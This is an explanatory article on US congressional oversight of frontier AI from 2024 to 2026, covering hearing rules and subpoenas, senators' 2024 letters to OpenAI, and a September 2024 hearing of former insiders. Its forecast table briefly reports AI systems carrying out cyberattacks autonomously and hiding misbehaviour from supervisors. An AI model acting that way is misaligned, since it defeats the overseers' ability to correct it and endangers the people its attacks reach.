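# Congressional oversight hearings on frontier AI risk, 2024 to 2026

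## What a congressional hearing can do and who controls it

Between 2024 and 2026, committees of the United States Congress held hearings on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day and the companies that build them. Members questioned former employees of those companies, executives, researchers and bereaved parents about how soon AI might match human abilities, whether people could lose control of it, and how the companies handle safety. Congress has two chambers, the House of Representatives and the Senate, and each leaves most of its detailed work to committees with their own subject areas, chairs and rules. A hearing is a committee session, usually public, where members hear and question witnesses.

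The starting point was a series of Senate hearings in 2023, among them the July session in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), where Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, testified alongside two prominent AI researchers. The main hearings since then were these:

| Date | Committee | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 17 September 2024 | Senate Judiciary (subcommittee) | Insiders' views of AI companies |
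| 8 May 2025 | Senate Commerce | American competitiveness in AI |
| 25 June 2025 | House China committee | AI and competition with China |
| 16 September 2025 | Senate Judiciary (subcommittee) | Harm from AI chatbots |
| 17 December 2025 | House Homeland Security | AI and cybersecurity |
| 4 June 2026 | House Homeland Security (subcommittee) | Frontier AI and homeland security |
| 30 September 2026 | Senate Homeland Security (subcommittee) | Risks from frontier AI |

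A few terms come up at nearly all of these hearings. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or beats people at most intellectual or economically valuable work. Companies and researchers draw that line in different places, so a forecast of when AGI will arrive is hard to use until the forecaster says what would count. Superintelligence is AI that is better than the best humans at nearly everything. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools and computers itself. Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, stop or direct an AI system, whether or not it is superintelligent.

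### Kinds of hearing

The Congressional Research Service's *Types of Committee Hearings* (2026), by the nonpartisan staff that serves all of Congress, distinguishes four types. A legislative hearing gathers information about one or more bills, or about a subject on which the committee expects to write one. An oversight hearing, strictly speaking, reviews how the executive branch carries out policy. An investigative hearing usually involves alleged wrongdoing, either by officials or by private people and companies whose conduct might call for a new law. (The fourth type, the confirmation hearing, is for presidential nominees.)

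On that scheme, questioning an AI company about its safety practices is investigative work, but Congress does not stick to the scheme. The Senate Judiciary Committee's official page for its September 2024 hearing, *Oversight of AI* (2024), has "oversight" in its title, although none of the four witnesses came from the executive branch. In ordinary use, an oversight hearing examines conduct or events without considering a particular bill, while a legislative hearing considers a specific bill or draft.

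Either kind of hearing is only loosely linked to lawmaking. A committee that holds a hearing has no duty to write a bill afterwards or to vote on one. A bill can also advance without a hearing, as the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) points out. A hearing does produce a public record, some attention from colleagues and the press, and information that members may use later.

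### The chair, the minority and the witness list

A committee's chair always comes from the chamber's majority party and picks the bills and issues on which the committee will act. In the House, the chair announces a hearing's date, place and subject at least a week ahead. *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (Hudiburg, 2025) explains that the chair can shorten that notice for good cause if the ranking member (the senior member from the minority party) agrees, or the committee can vote to shorten it. Once the subject is set, the committee does not have to hear testimony that strays from it.

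So which party holds each chamber matters a great deal. In 2024 Republicans ran the House and Democrats the Senate, so Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, presided over the September 2024 session. Axios' *The 118th Congress passed the fewest bills in decades* (2024) blamed the divided Congress for brinkmanship at every fiscal deadline. Republicans held both chambers, and every chair, in 2025 and 2026, so a Democrat who wanted a hearing on AI risk needed a Republican chair who wanted one too. Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 midterms, as the law firm WilmerHale described in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), and take over in January 2027.

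The minority has one right of its own. If a majority of the minority members ask before a hearing ends, they can call witnesses of their choosing on at least one day of it. Congress wrote this into law in 1970, and the rule now applies in both chambers, except in the Senate Appropriations Committee. Members seldom use it. The Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2025) says that chairs usually negotiate with the minority and invite at least some of its witnesses, partly because everyone knows the rule exists. When the minority does insist, as Democrats on the House Judiciary Committee did in 2005 over the Patriot Act, a surveillance law, the chair still sets the day and the room, decides whether the witnesses appear singly or as a panel and whether they take an oath, and can schedule more majority witnesses. Chairs keep much the same control under the Senate rule. The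 Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2015) says the rule is rarely used there partly because individual senators have so many other ways to delay business.

### Invitation and subpoena

Most witnesses come because a committee invites them. An invitation has no legal force, so a witness can decline it, as some AI executives did. The committee can then drop the matter, negotiate, or issue a subpoena, which is a legally binding order to testify or hand over documents.

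Who can issue a subpoena varies widely by committee. House rules let committees delegate the power to their chairs, and the law firm Gibson Dunn's *Congressional Investigations in the 119th Congress* notes that the rules of January 2025 kept the majority's ability to issue subpoenas without consulting the minority. Many committees extend some courtesy to the minority in their own rules. The Congressional Research Service's *A Survey of House and Senate Committee Rules on Subpoenas* (2026) reprints the text of these rules. The China committee delegates the power to its chair. The chair of House Homeland Security must notify the ranking member beforehand, and consult at least 24 hours ahead where practicable, but does not need the ranking member's agreement.

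Senate chairs have less freedom to issue subpoenas. At Judiciary, the chair needs the ranking member's agreement or a committee vote. At Commerce, the chair may issue a subpoena unless the ranking member objects within 72 hours, excluding weekends, in which case the question goes to a vote. Commerce's Republican chair, Ted Cruz, sought the power to issue subpoenas alone. By June 2025, Commerce had not adopted its rules, though nearly every other major investigative committee had. *Congressional Investigations and the Rules of the 119th Congress* (2025), a client briefing by the law firm Covington, attributed the delay to a likely dispute over Cruz's bid. The rule in the November 2026 survey still lets the ranking member object, so the bid seems to have failed.

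The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* lists the Senate Homeland Security Committee and its Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations as the only Senate panels whose chairs can issue subpoenas without the ranking member's consent. The full committee's chair only has to give the ranking member written notice and wait 72 hours, and can skip the wait by certifying that the subpoena is urgent. The committee's subcommittees may also write their own subpoena rules if they notify the full committee's two leaders.

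The majority party can override a ranking member's veto if its members vote together. The main drawback for the chair is that an override makes the dispute public and forces every member to take a side.

A committee can compel evidence only on matters within its jurisdiction. In *United States v. Rumely*, the Supreme Court found that a committee with authority over "lobbying activities" could not force answers from a man who had tried only to sway public opinion. This limit gives committees a reason to approach AI through subjects they already oversee, such as cybersecurity or competition with China.

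Enforcing a subpoena is slow, and Congress controls only part of the process. Wilfully defying a subpoena is a misdemeanour that carries a fine and up to a year in prison, but Congress has to refer the case to the Justice Department, which claims discretion over whether to prosecute. A conviction may not produce the subpoenaed documents, but a civil lawsuit can, because a court may order the witness to comply. A statute gives the Senate a clear route to court. The House has no equivalent, although it has sued successfully. In theory either chamber can also arrest a witness itself, but neither appears to have done so since the 1930s.

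A company with a sympathetic argument can refuse a congressional demand without penalty, because members sometimes back down before enforcement begins. When Frank Stanton, president of the broadcaster CBS, refused to give a House subcommittee unused footage from a documentary about the Pentagon, the full committee voted 25 to 13 to recommend contempt. Several members then voiced concern about the effect on the press, and the House sent the matter back to the committee.

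### Paper, oath and the five-minute round

Witnesses give most of their testimony in writing, and the opening remarks that viewers see are a summary of it. Senate committee rules usually require the written testimony 24 to 72 hours before the hearing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026). House committees work in a similar way, but they also require witnesses from outside government to attach a CV and disclose related federal grants and contracts, related payments from foreign governments over the past 36 months, and any role as a director, officer or adviser of an organisation with a stake in the subject. The House rule does not require witnesses to disclose shares, so a member who wants it on the record that a former employee of an AI company still holds its stock has to ask.

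Whether witnesses take an oath is mostly up to the committee's leaders. Senate committees rarely require one at legislative hearings but more often do at investigative ones. The Judiciary subcommittee that held the 2023 hearings swears in witnesses by custom. The oath matters less than it may seem, because lying to Congress is a crime either way. Perjury covers sworn testimony, and a second statute covers wilful false statements by unsworn witnesses, with a fine of up to $250,000, up to five years in prison, or both. The executive branch decides whether to prosecute under either law. Neither law applies easily to predictions, since a witness who says that AGI is three years away can be badly wrong without having lied.

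Members then question the witnesses. In the House, each member gets five minutes with each witness. The Senate has no chamber-wide limit, but several of its committees set the same one. Questioning usually alternates between the parties by seniority, though some committees favour whoever arrived first. Staff often write the questions. Answers count towards the five minutes, so a witness who talks slowly can use up most of a member's turn, and the next member may change the subject. This format is poorly suited to examining technical subjects in depth. House rules do let a committee give chosen members up to an hour of extended questioning, or let staff question a witness for up to an hour in total, as long as both parties get equal time.

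The other remedy is the question for the record, a written question that a member sends to a witness after the hearing. The witness has time to check the facts and consult a lawyer, and the committee may print the answer with the transcript. Senate committees must post a transcript or recording of a public hearing within 21 business days, but the printed volume can take far longer, so anyone who judges a hearing by the video alone, or too soon, may miss the most careful answers. The printed volume for the July 2023 AI hearing is dated 2024, and its contents page lists the witnesses' prepared statements and a newspaper article but no written answers.

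### How a bill moves, and where most bills stop

After a member introduces a bill, the chamber refers it to the committee with jurisdiction, or in the House sometimes to several. Most bills stop there. Committees receive far more bills than they can handle, and the chair chooses which ones get a hearing or a markup, the meeting at which members amend a bill and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. Chairs rarely schedule a markup unless they expect to win that vote, so a markup is a much better indication of a bill's prospects than a hearing.

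A bill that clears committee goes onto a calendar, a list of bills that the chamber could take up, and many never get further. In the House, the majority's leaders decide which bills reach the floor. They bring up most of these under a fast procedure that allows 40 minutes of debate and no amendments but requires a two-thirds vote. Most of the rest come up under terms that the Rules Committee writes for each bill.

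Passing a bill is harder in the Senate, because a simple majority cannot end debate on most questions. To force a vote, sixteen senators must sign a motion, the Senate must wait two days of session, and then usually sixty senators must vote to limit debate. Supporters may have to do this once to bring the bill up and again to reach a final vote. A faster route is unanimous consent, in which a senator asks the chamber to take up or pass a bill and it does so at once if nobody objects. One objection stops it. Senators often do this privately by telling their party leader that they would object, which is called placing a hold, and the leader then does not make the request. A bill with ninety-nine supporters can fail this way if the leaders will not spend several days of floor time on it.

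Both chambers must then pass identical text, and the president must sign it or let it become law without a signature. Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, but it seldom does.

*US Congress Legislature*, a page from the legislation-tracking service LegiScan, lists 19,315 measures introduced in 2023 and 2024, of which 275 were completed, or about one in seventy. A partial count for 2025 and 2026 shows 101 completed out of 16,767. Fewer bills were signed into law in the 2023–2024 Congress than in any other since at least the 1980s, according to data cited by Axios. Even so, most bills on any subject fail, so the failure of an AI bill is weak evidence that the hearing behind it went badly.

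A bill that has not become law when a two-year Congress ends dies, and its sponsors must reintroduce it in the next Congress. Committees also adopt their rules again in each new Congress, including their subpoena rules, though they tend to keep most of the old ones. The AI bills of 2025 and 2026 expire on 3 January 2027 if they have not become law, and the terms of the Republican chairs who decided which of them got a hearing end the same day.

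## Asking a company for answers by letter: the 2024 letters to OpenAI

Any member of Congress, including one who chairs no committee and cannot issue a subpoena, can write to a company for answers. Members may write alone or with colleagues from either party or chamber, and no committee has to approve the letter. The company has no legal duty to answer, and any deadline in the letter is only a request. Companies often answer anyway, because silence looks bad and because the senders may later vote on a bill or face the chief executive at a hearing. Senator Mark Warner wrote to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, on 14 May 2024 about deceptive AI content in elections, and Makanju (2024), its vice-president of global affairs, replied 15 days later.

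OpenAI received three more letters that summer about its safety work and its treatment of staff. They are a good test of questioning a company by letter, because journalists had already reported on many of the same issues and later reporting has supplied some of what OpenAI left out.

### What prompted the letters

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company promised the problem "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". (Compute is computing power, which in practice means access to specialised chips.)

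The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in the same week of May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Days later Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported from half a dozen sources that the team had never received anything close to 20%, and that managers had routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. One source disagreed with the others about when the shortage began, dating it to the team's first days, before the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety remained.

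Kokotajlo had refused to sign the papers that OpenAI gave to departing staff. Kelsey Piper of Vox obtained those papers in May 2024, and Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes her main findings. The agreement barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign risked losing equity they had already earned. In two cases that Piper reviewed, the employee had seven days to decide. When one of them declined to sign and sought a lawyer, OpenAI threatened instead that it could stop him from selling his equity.

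Kokotajlo put at risk equity worth about $2 million, according to Time's *Daniel Kokotajlo*. He estimated that it made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. Even after refusing, he was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined OpenAI.

Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision and that it embarrassed him. Vox's documents made it harder to believe that he had not known. Gizmodo noted that Altman had reportedly signed some of the papers containing the provision, as had Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, who later wrote OpenAI's reply to the senators.

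On 4 June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wanted AI companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously and without reprisal, and to accept open criticism. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but that many of the dangers that worried the signatories were not illegal.

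One or more anonymous whistleblowers filed a complaint about OpenAI with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements with employees made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC, required the company's consent before staff gave confidential information to federal authorities, and made staff give up the payments Congress had created to reward whistleblowers. They also gave a copy of their follow-up letter of 1 July to the office of Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican. Grassley's office passed the letter to the Associated Press, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*, and so helped produce the news coverage that senators soon responded to.

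### The three letters

| Date in 2024 | Senders | Deadline | Known response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July | Brian Schatz, Ben Ray Luján, Peter Welch and Mark Warner (Democrats); Angus King (independent) | 13 August | Letter from Jason Kwon, 31 July |
| 1 August | Chuck Grassley (Republican) | 15 August | Statement to the press |
| 8 August | Elizabeth Warren and Lori Trahan (Democrats) | 22 August | None known |

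Schatz and the other four signed the US Senate (2024) letter in their own names, not for a committee. They asked Altman 12 questions. Besides the computing pledge and the exit agreements, the questions covered how staff could raise concerns, how OpenAI protected its models from theft, whether outsiders could test models before release, and what misuse the company had seen after release. They also asked for documents showing how OpenAI would meet the voluntary safety commitments it had made to the White House in 2023.

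Grassley (2024) wrote as ranking member of the Budget Committee, a minority post without subpoena power. His staff had already asked OpenAI for records on 19 and 29 July. In the letter, he asked whether the company had removed the restrictive terms, and he requested the new versions. He also asked how often since 2023 employees had sought permission to give information to federal authorities, and how many SEC investigations the company had faced. In response, OpenAI's spokesperson told reporters that its policy protected the right to go to any government agency. Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024) also reported, citing Grassley's office, that the documents he wanted had not arrived.

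Warren and Trahan (2024), a senator and a House member from Massachusetts, wrote last and could follow up on OpenAI's earlier answers. Kwon had told the July group that OpenAI had opened an anonymous hotline in March. Warren and Trahan asked how many reports it had received, how many had reached the board, what had happened in each case, and whether OpenAI had punished anyone who used it. They also asked about Altman's personal investments, including whether anyone had required him to sell a holding or stay out of a decision. They cited a press estimate that the investments were worth at least $2.8 billion. Some were in companies that did business with OpenAI.

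A question is checkable if somebody could later show that the answer was wrong. Requests for numbers and documents work well because a later witness may contradict the answer. Warren and Trahan also asked which text would prevail if the employee handbook, which now promised freedom to report, conflicted with an agreement the employee had signed. That question has a definite answer, which a lawyer could check against the documents. The number of permission requests, which Grassley asked for, is checkable too, though a zero would have been hard to interpret because employees might have been too frightened to ask. The senators who wrote in July were less careful in places. They asked what security measures OpenAI had "or plan to put in place", which a company can answer by simply stating its intentions.

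### The computing pledge

The senators asked whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment to devote 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research. They asked the company to describe the steps it was taking if it did, and to give the actual percentage if it did not. This was a drafting mistake, because OpenAI had to give a figure only if it admitted it would not keep the commitment. Kwon replied that the company continued to uphold the commitment, and gave no percentage.

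The senators had also misquoted the pledge. OpenAI had promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by July 2023, spread over four years, for controlling superintelligence. The senators asked about a fifth of all its computing resources, for AI safety in general. Kwon's reply combined the two versions in OpenAI's favour. He limited the pledge to the resources OpenAI "had secured", as the original did, but kept the senators' broader purpose of "AI safety" and changed the four years to "a multi-year period".

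Kwon added that the commitment had always covered safety efforts across the company, not one team. The 2023 announcement partly supports this, since it said that many teams would contribute. But it also described work on the safety of existing products, including their misuse, as additional to the new effort. Stopping people from misusing ChatGPT could therefore count towards the 20% under Kwon's version but not under the original.

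The senators who wrote in July cited Kahn's article in a footnote but didn't use its warning that the compute promise was ambiguous. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had ever told the team whether the promise meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or perhaps 1% or 2% at first with most of it at the end. On the last reading, nobody can prove a breach until July 2027. The senators would have done better to quote the announcement exactly, then ask how much compute the 20% came to and how much of it OpenAI had used so far.

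In April 2026, a New Yorker investigation, quoted in TheZvi's *OpenAI #16*, reported estimates of the team's share of the company's compute. Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it put the share at between 1% and 2%. One researcher said that most of this was on the oldest chips. When Leike complained to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, she reportedly told him that the commitment had never been realistic. OpenAI disputes that it kept the better hardware for profitable work.

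These percentages are not directly comparable, because OpenAI's total compute was growing. Spread evenly, the pledge came to 5% of the July 2023 compute each year. For 1% to 2% of the current total to equal that amount, the total would have had to grow to between two and a half and five times its July 2023 size, and the team existed for less than a year. The team therefore very likely received less than the pledged rate, though other teams' work on the same problem might also count toward the pledge. OpenAI does not seem to have published the missing number since. The figure of about 20% in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) is the extra compute for monitoring models and is unrelated to the 2023 pledge.

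### The exit agreements

The senators asked OpenAI to confirm that it would not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements. Kwon confirmed this except for mutual agreements, in which the company had also promised not to criticise the employee (NDTV, 2024).

They then asked whether OpenAI would remove any other terms that could punish employees for speaking out, such as a power to exclude them from tender offers. In a tender offer, a private company arranges for investors to buy shares from its staff. OpenAI's shares did not trade on a stock exchange, so a former employee excluded from these sales could hold shares worth millions of dollars and have no practical way to sell them. Piper had reported a similar threat in May.

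Kwon answered that OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so, whatever agreements people had signed. But the senators had asked about selling equity, and an employee can keep their shares without being able to sell them. A reader checking a reply for evasion can start by looking for the question's key term. If the reply uses a related term instead, the company has probably answered a different question.

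OpenAI had also given the press nearly the same sentence after the first Vox story, and Futurism quoted it in May. Searching a company's old statements for the main sentences of its reply takes a few minutes, and a match means the company wrote the sentence before it saw the question.

OpenAI's spokesperson told reporters that the company had voided non-disparagement terms "for all current and former employees", which sounds broader than NDTV's description of a promise with an exception. Only the documents could resolve the difference. Grassley had asked for the revised agreements, and Warren and Trahan asked for copies of the messages that OpenAI had sent to staff in May and July.

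### Government testing before release

The senators asked whether OpenAI would commit to making its next foundation model (the large general model on which it builds products) available to US agencies for testing before release. Kwon wrote that the company was "moving towards an agreement" to give the US AI Safety Institute, the government body set up to test advanced AI, early access. Altman posted much the same on social media the next day.

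The senators had asked for a promise, but Kwon's sentence only described talks, and it would have stayed true if those talks had collapsed a week later. Readers can test such replies by asking what would make them false, since a company has made almost no commitment if almost nothing could falsify its statement.

OpenAI's vague answer was still fairly honest, because the company could not announce terms it was still negotiating. On 29 August 2024, the institute announced a signed agreement with OpenAI covering access to major new models before and after their release. Warren and Trahan had already raised a more important question, whether the agreement would let the institute delay or stop a release. The announcement described access and joint research but did not mention such a power.

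Kwon had also written that a "Deployment Safety Board" would approve the release of models above a certain level of capability, but he did not give the level. Warren and Trahan asked for the level, the board's decision process, and a chart showing who could veto a release and who could overrule the veto.

### What the letters added to the press coverage

Most of the pressure on OpenAI came earlier, from journalists. In May, two months before Schatz and his colleagues wrote, the company had already disowned the threat to vested equity and begun releasing most former staff from their agreements. Sayidali and colleagues credit media coverage for this reversal, and the dates support them. The senators took most of their own material from news reports and listed five in their first footnote.

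Still, OpenAI had not responded when the reporter Kahn asked about the computing pledge, but it answered five senators in nine days, nearly two weeks before their deadline. The reply gave Congress a named executive's written account of the pledge, the exit terms and the testing talks. Even an evasive account is useful, because it commits the company to a position that other people can test. Eight days later, Warren and Trahan quoted Kwon's letter back to the company, and Senator Grassley's office has since cited the senator's own letter as background to his whistleblower bill.

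Warren and Trahan wrote their letter partly for publicity. They gave it exclusively to The Verge, which published it in *Democrats push Sam Altman on OpenAI's safety record* (2024). This is a reasonable tactic for senders who cannot compel a reply, since their leverage comes mostly from the threat of embarrassment. But the coverage may satisfy everyone involved, leaving the company little reason to send the documents.

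The letters seem to have changed little at OpenAI beyond what press coverage had already changed. There is no public sign that they produced the percentage, the revised agreements or a direct answer on tender offers. Grassley had no subpoena to use when the records did not come, and none of the other senders was writing for a committee that might issue one. Senators could at least question former staff in person, as a Senate subcommittee did with some of them that September. Members faced the same limit two years later, when Casar (2026), a House Democrat, told Altman that a reply about cybersecurity incidents was "insufficient" because OpenAI had not released the logs he had requested.

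## Hearing from former insiders: the Senate hearing of September 2024

On 17 September 2024, less than six weeks after Warren and Trahan wrote to Altman, three former employees of large AI companies and one former OpenAI director testified under oath to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was the ranking Republican. It was the subcommittee's sixth AI hearing of that Congress, according to *Blumenthal & Hawley to Hold Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, from Blumenthal's office.

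The two senators had already drafted a framework for an AI law. It would license companies doing high-risk AI work, set up an independent oversight body, require labels on AI-generated content and make companies liable for harm. Executives had testified at earlier hearings, and Hawley said in his opening remarks that this one would start to test their promises. Hendrix (2024) published the whole exchange as *Transcript* on the website Tech Policy Press.

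### The four witnesses

William Saunders worked on OpenAI's technical staff for three years, in the team that became Superalignment, before resigning in February 2024. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), he could speak from experience about the company's security, its release schedules and his team's struggle for resources. For anything that happened after he left, he relied on much the same public material as everyone else.

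Helen Toner sat on the nonprofit board that governed OpenAI from 2021 until November 2023, when the board tried and failed to remove Altman. She was never an employee, and a director mostly knows what managers tell the board. In *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024), she also drew on her research at Georgetown University and her contacts across the industry. Confidentiality obligations limited what she could add when senators pressed her.

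Margaret Mitchell, a computer scientist, joined Google in 2016 and started a team there called Ethical AI. She helped introduce model cards, short documents that describe what a model is for and how well it works for different groups of people. By 2024 she was chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for others to download, though she testified in a personal capacity. Much of her *Written Testimony* (2024) concerns how developers choose and examine training data.

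David Evan Harris worked on the civic integrity and responsible AI teams at Facebook, later Meta, from 2018 to 2023. In *Written Testimony of David Evan Harris* (2024), he focused on elections, lobbying and deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video). He told the senators that AGI was outside his field.

The "insiders" in the hearing's title had very different kinds of knowledge. Only Saunders and Toner could describe OpenAI, the company the senators asked about most, from the inside.

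### Claims the witnesses could vouch for

Insider testimony mixes what witnesses saw, what they inferred from it, and what they predict. Having worked at a company helps a witness a great deal in reporting what happened there, but much less in predicting what AI will do in three years.

Saunders made the most serious claim from direct experience. He testified that for long periods, security holes would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass OpenAI's access controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. A thief who copies a model can run it without the company's safeguards. In Hendrix's transcript, Saunders attributes the holes to OpenAI's reluctance to adopt security measures that would reduce "research velocity".

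Other evidence supports Saunders's warning that people could take models out of OpenAI, but does not confirm the details. Dataconomy reported that OpenAI's executives told staff about a security breach in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual. Some employees worried that China could exploit similar weaknesses. In September 2026, Casar wrote to Altman about a different fault. He said OpenAI's account of that summer's cybersecurity incidents revealed "improper sandboxing", a failure to confine AI models to a sealed environment.

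No senator asked Saunders when the security holes existed, how long they stayed open or whether OpenAI had closed them. This was a serious omission, because the committee could have questioned the company about his answers and asked for its security records.

Saunders also said that OpenAI would give customers a release date and only then decide how much safety work to do. One of Toner's two examples of the same pressure involved the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI and Microsoft had set up and which Kwon had described to senators that summer as a safeguard. In the board's early days, Microsoft released GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without its approval. This was strictly speaking Microsoft's fault, but the safeguard had failed. Warren and Trahan had apparently raised the same incident, since The Verge described their complaint about a 2022 test of an unreleased GPT-4.

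Toner's other example was GPT-4o, the model behind a new voice assistant, which OpenAI launched the day before a Google event. Staff had reportedly complained that the company could not fully carry out its safety commitments in time. Toner had left the board months earlier and said she was passing on what others had reported, but a viewer could easily give both examples the same weight. A senator can distinguish them by asking the witness how she knows about each.

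There was evidence of deadline pressure at other companies too. Harris attached a New York Times investigation based on corporate documents and interviews with more than 80 executives and researchers. It describes a Google meeting in December 2022, less than two weeks after ChatGPT's release, where the company's top lawyer, Kent Walker, presented a "green lane" to speed up safety approvals. Staff eventually won a compromise in which Google would limit its own release and call it an experiment. A Google spokeswoman told the newspaper that the executives' review group had no power to decide how products would be released.

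Mitchell and Harris explained why safety staff tend to lose such arguments. Google gave promotions and raises to people who launched things. Mitchell told Blumenthal that nobody gets promoted for preventing bad headlines, so people who work on safety rise more slowly and seldom reach positions where they could change the company. Model cards were partly a way around this, because the team could "launch" a document and have it count as an achievement. Harris recalled an acquaintance at Facebook who avoided teams like his because their members could never show impact in a performance review.

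These accounts are convincing because the witnesses came from three companies and had done different jobs, yet described much the same incentives. Later allegations fit the pattern but are weaker evidence. Insurance Journal's *Parents Slam OpenAI, Character.AI Over Safety in Senate Hearing* (2025) reports that Matthew Raine, whose son died by suicide, accused OpenAI of putting speed and market share ahead of young people's safety. Raine was suing the company and had not worked there.

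### Claims they inferred

Saunders inferred from the rushed testing that OpenAI might miss dangerous capabilities in future models. He cited o1, announced a few days before the hearing, which could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. Saunders had left OpenAI seven months earlier, so this was not inside knowledge. It was also an odd example of a missed danger, since testing had evidently found the capability. Saunders credited OpenAI with pioneering some of that testing.

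Some people in the industry thought OpenAI was overselling o1. The Washington Times (2024) quoted Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, who said that giving the impression that such systems are human was "cheap snake oil and marketing". But OpenAI went on to treat the biological risk as real. From May 2025 it let the British government's AI Security Institute test its safeguards against biological misuse, and OpenAI says the institute's access included versions of its models with some guardrails removed.

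Hawley tried to find out whether Altman had misled the subcommittee. He read out an assurance like those in Altman's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), that before releasing any new system OpenAI tests it extensively, brings in outside experts and improves its behaviour, and asked whether it was accurate. Toner said the company's activities could accurately be described that way, but the important questions were how much testing was enough, who decided, and what incentives they had. Such an assurance would be true whether a safety team helped to design a product from the start or received it a couple of weeks before the launch with instructions to do what it could.

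Hawley then asked whether OpenAI was doing enough to protect the public. Toner said it depended on how fast the research went. She had serious concerns if the company's most aggressive predictions were right, and was somewhat less worried if they were wrong. Because her judgement was conditional, a committee could return to it as the technology advanced.

Toner testified mainly about the gap between what people inside AI companies expected and what policymakers thought they expected. People in Washington often treated talk of AGI as science fiction or marketing, but it was a serious goal inside the companies, and many of the people pursuing it thought that success could be extremely dangerous. Toner had seen this for herself, and she also quoted public statements in her footnotes, including Dario Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale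 of human civilization". She inferred that the companies' safety efforts did not match their own expectations.

Harris pointed to a gap between what chief executives said about regulation and what their lobbyists did. He attached quotations from ten chief executives who favoured some form of AI regulation. In California, where he had helped write two bills on election deepfakes, he had watched industry lobbyists ask legislators at the last minute to change "shall" to "may", which turns a duty into an option. He suspected the lobbyists were not talking to the chief executives.

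Harris also concluded that voluntary self-regulation does not work. His main example was Facebook's decision in 2018 to show fewer viral videos, after which TikTok took the audience and Facebook went back to short videos. One case from social media cannot establish a general rule, but it illustrates how a company that restrains itself can lose users to competitors. The later record on AI is mixed. OpenAI voluntarily gave outsiders considerable access, as with the British tests. But in a September 2026 letter, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) complained of reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing of serious failures by its AI agents.

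### Forecasts and when they fall due

The most precise forecast came at the end of the session, when Blumenthal said he would not ask when AI would be as smart as people unless the witnesses wanted to answer. Saunders answered and, according to Hendrix's transcript, put the chance of "something that could be catastrophically dangerous" within about three years at no less than 10%. He said that many people at OpenAI talked in similar terms, but that it would probably take longer.

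| Forecast | Witness | Falls due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is plausible in as little as three years | Saunders | September 2027 | Not yet due |
| At least a 10% chance of something catastrophically dangerous in about three years | Saunders | During 2027 | Not yet due |
| AGI in one to three years | Toner, on what some insiders believed | September 2025 to September 2027 | One-year estimate wrong, the rest not yet due |
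| AGI in 10 or 20 years | Toner, on what many insiders believed | 2034 to 2044 | Not yet due |
| AI systems carry out cyberattacks autonomously | Saunders | No date given | Has happened, without a catastrophe |
| AI systems hide misbehaviour from their supervisors | Saunders | No date given | Partly borne out |
| AI helps to create novel biological weapons | Saunders | No date given | No publicly known case |

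Saunders's three-year forecast is easy to misquote. TechTarget's *Former OpenAI associates fear AGI, lack of U.S. AI policy* correctly reported that he called AGI plausible in that time, but omitted his later remark that the danger would probably take longer to arrive. Similarly, Toner had written that many insiders expected AGI within 10 or 20 years and some in as little as one to three, but Blumenthal called one to three years "the latest prediction" in his opening statement.

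Saunders used OpenAI's definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and anyone checking his forecast in September 2027 should use it too. Even then, the word "plausible" makes the forecast almost impossible to prove wrong, since a plausible event may not happen. The 10% figure is better, but a single outcome cannot test it, because Saunders thought that probably nothing catastrophically dangerous would exist by the end of 2027. He also described the estimate as one he had weighed before leaving OpenAI, so the three years may run from early 2024. A senator could have asked what he expected to see in the meantime.

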